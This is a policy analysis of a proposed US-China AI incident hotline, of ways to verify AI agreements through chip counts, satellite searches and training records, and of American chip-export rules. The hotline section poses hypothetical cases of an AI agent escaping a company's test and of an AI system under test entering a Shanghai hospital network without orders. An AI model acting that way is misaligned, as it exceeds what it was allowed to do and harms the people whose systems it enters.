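The Chinese government's decision-making also slows communication. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that officials will not talk to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer", AsiaOne reports. Junior officers have little authority to speak for themselves. Callers must also give 48 hours' notice to use the defence line.

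A channel for AI incidents should carry written messages, which reach the other government even if no senior person there is ready to talk by telephone. Both governments could also authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm receipt and send a short holding reply. An official in Beijing could then write "received, we are checking" without needing permission from the leadership.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI staff the American end of the line, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration the Chinese end. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes usually disrupt military contacts first. Jiang wants a dedicated military line because the most dangerous exchanges could happen between armed forces.

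Both arguments are sound, and they concern different incidents. A civilian line suits cases such as an AI agent escaping from a company's test, and a military line suits cases such as a drone losing contact in the South China Sea. The governments could connect the two lines so that either duty desk can forward a message to the other at once. China's one-page statement gave few details of the promised memorandum on military crisis communication, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

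The Treasury leads the dialogue for the United States, but the State Department is a more obvious home for the line because it has run the American end of a similar one for decades. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Duty officers there send each other notices of missile launches and other information that arms-control agreements require. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this arrangement for the AI line, with a deputy from CAISI.

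### The message, its proof and the reply

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 shows why written messages are better than conversation. Ruhl recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope the messenger went straight to the telegraph office. The hotline that followed was a teletype link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other had time to translate the message and think before answering.

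The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. A warning about an AI accident would similarly need to explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion.

A fixed format would make such a message quicker to write and harder to misread. A brief proposal titled *Incident reporting* suggests a description of the model, the nature of the failure, its effects, whether the developer has contained it and what will follow. Most of that is useful, but a description of the model can wait for the review. The first message could instead contain:

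- when and where the incident began, as far as the sender knows
- what the system has done, without technical details of how
- whether the sender considers it accidental, unauthorised, criminal or still under investigation
- whether the activity continues and when the sender expects to stop it
- when the next update will come

In the imaginary hospital case, an American duty officer might write: "An AI system under test in the United States has entered a hospital network in Shanghai. Nobody ordered this. We expect to stop it by 18:00 GMT and will write again at 19:00." The officer could send this within minutes, and Chinese technicians could check whether the activity had stopped by 18:00.

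Authentication matters more than it did in 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, because AI can now produce convincing false messages. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring. The hotline's designers solved a similar problem with coding tapes, which each government delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. A modern channel could use digital signatures, with the keys exchanged in person, and confirm urgent messages over a second line. It should also run on equipment separate from the public internet, which an AI incident might disrupt.

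Bessent's remarks imply that warnings should be prompt, but neither government has promised a reply. *Incident reporting* suggests sending a notice within 48 hours, which would be reasonable for minor cases but far too slow for an ongoing intrusion. The governments could set separate deadlines of 15 minutes to confirm receipt, two hours for a holding reply and 24 hours for a first account of the facts. Only the last should need approval from senior officials.

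### Tests and reviews

Operators in Washington and Moscow tested the 1963 hotline every hour. The risk reduction centres stayed in practice through their ordinary work, exchanging more than 25,000 notices under New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' nuclear arsenals. This experience also made it easier to extend the centres' role to cyber incidents, which the two governments did in 2013. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the centres' link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

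An AI channel would need the same kind of routine. Each side could send a test message every day and run a full exercise every three months, using an invented incident that neither duty desk has seen in advance. The exercise would show, for example, whether a laboratory can reach its government on a Sunday and whether the translators understand words such as "agent" the same way.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best precedent for reviewing incidents afterwards. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been following and harassing each other at sea, and sometimes collided. The agreement set rules for keeping their distance, banned simulated attacks and established common signals. Naval officers from both countries also met every year to review incidents and complaints, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The officers discussed a narrow subject with little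 publicity, and their own sailors were in danger.

China and the United States have a weaker equivalent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which provides for regular talks on safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as the model for a standing group that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. But China cancelled the maritime talks over Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

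For AI, scientists who test models and engineers from the company concerned could review incidents. They would start with a timeline of when the system first acted, when the company noticed, when its government knew and when the other government confirmed the warning. For the Australian case, it would divide the 84 days into time lost in detection and time lost in reporting, which need different remedies.

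### Warnings that reveal too much or deceive

A warning can reveal that a laboratory's controls failed, that its model can break into a certain kind of system, or that a hospital's defences are weak. The reply can reveal how much the receiver had already detected. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

Elmgren and Koh would therefore keep participation voluntary and restrict messages to technical facts about the incident, with no exchange of intelligence. Chan also suggests beginning with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. A government can describe what a system did and whether it has stopped without explaining how it got in, and can send details of a software flaw later, once the owners have repaired it. *Incident reporting* also proposes making reports confidential and free of penalties, which would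 help if a company feared that Beijing or Washington would use its report to justify sanctions.

The drawback of voluntary participation is that a government can stay silent when a warning would embarrass it. War on the Rocks points out that states easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on transparency between armed forces. A reasonable compromise would let each side decide what to send but require it to confirm every message it receives.

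Deception is harder to prevent. A government could attack and then claim that an AI system had acted by accident. The more often an attacker would make this claim, the less the receiver should believe it. Suppose that Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of attacks. A warning should then raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.45 + 0.15). If Washington would also claim an accident after 90 per cent of attacks, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

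A warning should include a time by which the activity will end, because the receiver can check whether it does, and this helps distinguish an accident from an attack. In an invented example, the receiver starts with a 75 per cent probability that the activity is an accident. The activity stops at the promised time in 80 per cent of genuine accidents but in only 20 per cent of false claims, because an attacker usually wants to continue. If the activity does stop on time, the probability of an accident rises to about 92 per cent.

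The receiver should also remain free to disconnect its systems and defend itself, so that an attacker cannot gain much time by sending a false warning. If a government lies once, the other will be less likely to believe its next true warning, but that is a weak deterrent if the first attack could be decisive. For smaller incidents, which are likely to be far more common, both governments have good reason to keep their warnings credible.

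## Agreeing rules for AI development and checking them

The incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Rules for AI development could prevent some incidents, but each government would want to know that the other was following the rules. The two governments can compare testing methods without inspections, but a limit on training would need far more checking, because neither would accept one if the other could train a larger model in secret.

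| Agreement | What someone would have to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Almost nothing, because each side can try the methods itself | Bessent expects one; neither government has published any results |
| Human control of military decisions | Command systems, which neither side will open, so the promise rests on self-interest | A statement on nuclear weapons (2024) and an unwritten understanding on other forces (2026) |
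| Shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Test results, and whether the tested model is the one in use | No agreement |
| Limits on large training runs | Every large data centre, including hidden ones | No agreement |
| Joint research on the best models | All of the above, and whether either country keeps a better model elsewhere | A proposal by two academics |

### Comparing tests

The Straits Times reported that Bessent's speech of 10 November covered methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Chinese open-weight models would be good ones to test first, because nobody would have to reveal a secret model. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could download the same model, run the same test of its ability to write malicious software, and compare scores. If the scores differed, the scientists would look for the reason in their procedures,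 such as how many attempts or which tools they gave the model.

Both sides would probably keep some test questions secret, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is partly a list of what the builder needs to know.

### Human control of military decisions

The statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that informs that decision. If an AI system analyzes satellite data and warns a general that missiles will land in six minutes, a human still gives the order but has no time to check the warning.

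In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University, Sun (2026) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Sun proposes that the two countries divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risk at each, and agree on red lines. Sun also suggests that they could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and use unofficial dialogues to discuss extending it to other strategic weapons.

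The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 goes beyond nuclear weapons, but its content is uncertain. Bessent described it two ways in the same television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A warship's automatic gun, which fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react, might break the first version but not the second.

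VOA found that neither government had included the understanding on military AI in a statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi's call for AI always to remain under human control, which is broader and does not mention military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

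Inspectors could do little to check the promise. They would need access to both armed forces' command software, and even then a programmer could change it after they left. The promise still has some value because no leader wants a machine to start a war without an order. The danger comes from the pressure to react quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. If each side expects the other to hand more decisions to machines, both may do so.

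A written version could list the decisions that need a human, such as striking the other country's territory, sinking a ship or disabling a satellite, and exempt automatic defence against incoming missiles. Officers could then test the wording against hypothetical scenarios. Liao says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war, so this work would be useful even if the governments never signed the text.

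### Shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold requires a developer to take certain precautions once a model can do a certain thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk is unmanageable, they would have to reduce it before releasing the model on a large scale.

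Verifying compliance with such a rule takes more than an honest test result, because a company could pass the test with a weaker model and sell a stronger one. To prevent this, a neutral secretariat could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code computed from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone can check an open-weight model against its fingerprint, but for a closed model the secretariat would need evidence from the company's own servers.

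Timing matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. China would have to accept tests before publication, and its companies publish often. Beijing would be more likely to agree if American closed models faced the same test at the same stage. (Whether either country lets the other's models into its market is a separate decision.)

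Negotiators would also need common categories of risk. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks. Technical staff could compare that classification with American ones and start with the few risks that appear in both countries' lists, such as biological weapons.

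### What the governments have ruled out

A limit on training would go further and slow the development of the most capable models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. Trump played down the idea, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

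Trump was firmer in Shenzhen, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation and opposed "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet on 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump has therefore ruled out global rules and a general slowdown, but perhaps not a narrow agreement with China.

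China's position is less explicit. Asked about the calls to slow down, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not refuse outright to slow down. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, and the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The next day Guo said that China gives development and security equal weight. Beijing seems to reject any slowdown that comes with American chip controls, and has not said whether it would accept one that applied equally to both countries.

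American leaders have a similar worry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance, who could not say whether he would support a pause, because China might not pause too. Better verification could answer that objection, but it would not persuade a president to pause if he wants to win the AI race.

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, proposes that the two countries build the world's best models together. The proposal aims to end the race without slowing AI.

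Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a government that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. In an arms race, by contrast, a government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. But a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. They argue that if the leader gave its rival a copy of each new model, the rival would catch up at once and neither could use a lead to dominate the other.

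A promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep its best model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib's answer is to make the shared laboratory better than any other:

- It would merge a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek.
- Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and it would recruit the best researchers from both countries.
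- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one.
- The two countries would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

The comparison with weapons holds for a complete ban on AI but is less convincing for a limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues under which countries would stop large-scale training but could keep running existing models. They would lose future benefits but keep the ones they already have.

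Secrecy is a bigger problem. The laboratory reassures both countries only if neither has a better one, so each would still have to search the other's territory for secret training. Moving the best researchers into one building would make a secret project harder to staff, but governments could keep some of them at home. The laboratory would also have to share models that can find weaknesses in computer networks. The United States restricts Mythos 5 to approved users on its own soil and seems very unlikely to give such a model to China's security services.

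Control would be just as hard to divide. With equal votes, the two governments could deadlock over when a model was too dangerous to train further. Each would also hold a copy of the base model and could remove its safeguards. In a crisis over Taiwan, the government hosting the laboratory could seize it.

Requiring the United States and China to divide computing power equally would probably end the negotiations. If the rule covered all their computing power, each would have 41 per cent of the world's total, on Epoch AI's figures, and the United States would have to transfer about three times as much as China has now. In November the US government was moving away from such a transfer.

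A smaller laboratory could avoid most of these problems by developing equipment for checking agreements instead of developing models. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices that both sides have examined and small computing clusters that both can guard. American and Chinese engineers would have good reason to build these together, because neither government would trust a device that the other had built alone.

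### What a large training run needs

Both a training limit and a joint laboratory depend on finding secret training runs. How hard that is depends on their size. Suppose the two governments agreed that neither would use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without the other's consent. (An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.)

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14. The calculation is then:

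- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 90 days = about 32,000 chips

A developer with 32,000 H100s could therefore finish in three months. Nvidia makes that much computing power in about 12 hours and Huawei in about two weeks, according to production estimates for 2026. These chips would be less than 2 per cent of the computing power China held at the end of 2025.

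The electricity is harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this run would need about 32 megawatts day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove with large cooling equipment. The run also needs fast connections between the chips, a large hardware delivery and skilled staff, all of which leave some evidence.

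### Looking for a hidden run

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners claim and that no large data centre is missing from the list, and they would need more than one method to do both.

| Method | What it detects | How it can miss | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres | Claims that conflict with images, sales or power records | Nobody declares the site | Yes, if both governments agree on a form |
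| Chip counts | Chips missing from known sites | The chips were sold before counting began | Partly; there is no joint register |
| Location checks built into chips | A chip outside its permitted area | The chip lacks the feature, or someone has copied its secret key | Almost; about a year away |
| Inspections | False counts, broken seals, unexplained equipment | Inspectors do not know the site or cannot enter it | The methods are, but there is no inspectorate |
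| Records of training runs | A declared job that was larger than claimed | The records are false, or the run used undeclared chips | Not against a determined government |
| Interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and orders to cheat | Staff are loyal or frightened | Yes, with uncertain results |

Each government would first declare the location, owner, power supply and number of chips of each of its large data centres. Satellites could then be used to look for others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or big chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital, and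 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records are a useful second check, although a steady load might come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other computing as AI training. An unusual electricity bill should therefore prompt inspectors to visit, but it does not prove cheating.

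Chips are easiest to count at the factory. One Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A register could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Including Huawei's chips would require Chinese factories to open their production records too.

Older chips are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly thirty times the number required in the example. Some of these may have been smuggled into China. Beijing could not declare them without admitting that its companies had evaded American law, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

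A location check shows whether a chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip in Malaysia had not gone to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among the methods that regulators could introduce in about a year, and suggests that these methods could also help monitor international agreements. Inspectors would still have to find out what a chip was doing, because location checks show only where it is.

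During an inspection, a team would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, examine the network cables and install cameras and seals. "Challenge" inspections would let the team visit an undeclared site at short notice. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, should be designed to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. The host could object that inspectors might steal a model, so they would need to work without seeing its parameters or training data.

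Records of training runs are meant to let inspectors check how a model was trained. A developer would keep a log of the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of the run. An inspector would choose a few stretches of the log at random and rerun that training on a separate computing cluster that both sides trusted. If a tenth of the log were false, 20 random checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.9^20). If only a hundredth were false, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

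The inspector would also add up the declared jobs and compare the total with the data centre's capacity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If its owner declared jobs worth only 6 million, the missing 3 million would be enough for the forbidden run. With a measurement error of 5 per cent, the owner could still hide 450,000 chip-days a quarter, but would need more than six quarters to complete the run.

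Other tools could make the records harder to forge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, as raw evidence for later checks. Chips could also count their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work began now, that would mean 2032 at the earliest. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to detect cheating by a government that controls the software.

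None of these records would cover an undeclared data centre, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, but a secret run needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and guards, any of whom could reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest methods to introduce because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a government project would take an enormous risk, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to show a neutral secretariat how they know something.

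Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a secret site would together have an 88 per cent chance. But if the builder puts the site under a mountain and gives it its own power plant, satellites and electricity records both fail, and the combined chance is lower.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively hides it. The run in the example falls within that range. A 2026 agreement could make such a run expensive and risky, but could not guarantee that anyone would discover it within the 90 days.

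### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Even if compute could be measured perfectly, the threshold would soon become less useful, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed halves every year. A capability that now takes 32,000 H100s running for 90 days would take 8,000 over the same 90 days in two years, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. In five years it would take 1,000, with cooling equipment similar to a hospital's.

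A developer that wanted to cheat and was willing to wait could already achieve part of this. It could complete the same 10^26 operations on about 8 megawatts by using 8,000 chips for a year instead of 32,000 for three months.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the threshold, but smaller runs are harder to find. The table applies the same calculation to other limits.

| Limit on operations | H100s for a 90-day run | Approximate power | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? | Where the number appears |
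|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes | Ban in two treaty proposals |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes | Suggested new threshold for the EU's AI law |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Probably not | Current EU threshold for extra duties; ban in one proposal |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | No | Ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |

Scher and colleagues recognize that 320 chips cannot be found from space, so their draft would move AI chips into monitored facilities and set the threshold for monitoring at the equivalent of just 16 H100s. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding chips, but far more companies would have to accept inspections.

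Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed number catches more ordinary models each year. Some researchers therefore want the EU to move from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, want thresholds to fall to keep covering dangerous capabilities. Both concerns are sound, and they show that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger over time. It also misses distillation, runs that developers split among several sites, and later training of an existing model.

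A mediating body could use a technical annex to set the training-compute threshold above which the rules apply, and review it every six months. Its staff would propose changes, and both governments would have to approve them. The annex could also include capability tests, so that the rules covered small models that fall below the threshold but have dangerous abilities.

### Two nuclear bargains

The United States has proposed international control of a powerful technology to a rival before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

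The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and destroyed first and the controls settled later. The Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

To Moscow, the Baruch Plan meant opening Soviet territory and giving up its own programme while the Americans still had the only bombs. A freeze on computing power would put China in a similar position, because inspectors would arrive while the United States was still far ahead. The two governments could reduce this problem by acting in matched steps, such as each opening a data centre of the same size to inspectors on the same day.

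The International Atomic Energy Agency succeeded with a more modest offer. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957 with the Soviet Union among its members. Countries could get materials and expertise for nuclear power if they accepted inspections to show that they were not using this help to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the inspections to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons.

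Part of that bargain would suit AI, because the United States controls chips that Chinese developers want and inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods. Ansari describes an existing proposal for an International AI Agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The American offer may not be attractive enough, though. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built its own supply. China would be unlikely to open its data centres in return for chips it does not want to buy, so the United States would have to offer better ones than its rules now allow. The terms would have to come from the talks on chip licences.

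Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can learn a great deal by measuring enrichment. The same AI chips, however, can train a medical model or a cyber weapon. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access can copy it to a disk, and inspectors cannot undo that by counting chips.

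After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need similar inspection rights from the beginning, because undeclared chips are its weakest point.

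The largest difference is who accepts inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep nuclear weapons, and both open only selected civilian sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agency on that model could supply chips to third countries in return for inspections, but it would do little to restrain the United States and China, which each want the most capable models for themselves.

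For those two, the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a closer model. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chinese and American teams could similarly check what leaves AI chip assembly plants in both countries, although much of the important production is in Taiwan, where Beijing's inspectors would be unwelcome.

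A first exchange could be much smaller. An American company could supply 10,000 chips to a monitored data centre in China, and the United States could open a data centre of equal size to Chinese inspectors. Both governments would learn whether inspectors can do their work without stealing secrets. The arrangement would exclude Huawei's production and nearly all American computing power, so neither side would risk much if it failed.

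## Licensing trade in chips and computing power

Even a trial exchange of 10,000 chips would need an American export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under rules it has changed every year since 2022. China has built a similar system for the minerals that American industry needs. Each government writes its rules alone and learns how the other reacts afterwards.

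### From the 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of the fastest AI chips, goods for building supercomputers, and machines for making advanced chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The chip limit covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made a version of its H100 with slower connections, the H800, and sold it legally in China.

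BIS responded after a year with a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023 (BIS, 2023). The revision dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A year later, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines.

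In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The new policy also covers AMD's MI325X and similar chips whose total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, are too fast to qualify.

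According to Baker McKenzie (2026), an exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, arrange for an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and show that the buyer screens its own customers and guards against improper remote use. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where the government can collect the 25 per cent tariff on advanced AI chips that Pillsbury describes.

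### The limit on rented computing power

A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could still rent one in Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new BIS rule on remote access as a large exception to that position. BIS (2026) said that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

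A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP, and only the chips that these companies use count towards the limit, so a centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 500 to a Chinese customer without a licence.

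A data centre stays within the limit with up to 758 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,824 is 758.3). With B200s, it reaches the limit at 333 chips. Sites count together if they are "linked". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains "linked" as sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between sites as one system.

| What one Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
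|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s at one site | 9.5 million | No |
| 600 H100s at one site, 300 at an unconnected site | 9.5 million and 4.7 million | No |
| 600 H100s at one site, 300 at a linked site | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 2,000 B200s at one site | 72 million | Yes |

The last row resembles a real arrangement. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had rented the chips in Norway from the British company Nscale through a subsidiary in Singapore. That subsidiary provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

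Lawyers seem to disagree on whether to add together the computing power of separate customers. Suppose four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building. Each uses 4.7 million TPP, for a total of 19 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that covered "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the four together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power "per customer group", which would leave each of the four below the limit. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but an operator who guesses wrong could break American law.

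Passing the limit may also affect a data centre's other customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the requirement as covering advanced chips on their way to such a data centre, apparently including chips for those customers. One large Chinese tenant could therefore make it harder for a French or Japanese tenant to expand.

Suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are and obtain records of the centre's own checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The controls also apply to intermediaries, such as a start-up in Singapore that trains a model for a Chinese company. They continue after delivery. According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that starts using its existing chips to serve Chinese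 customers above the limit must get permission for that change of use. Operators that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also now requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to them, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but cannot rent more than 758 H100s to ByteDance without permission.

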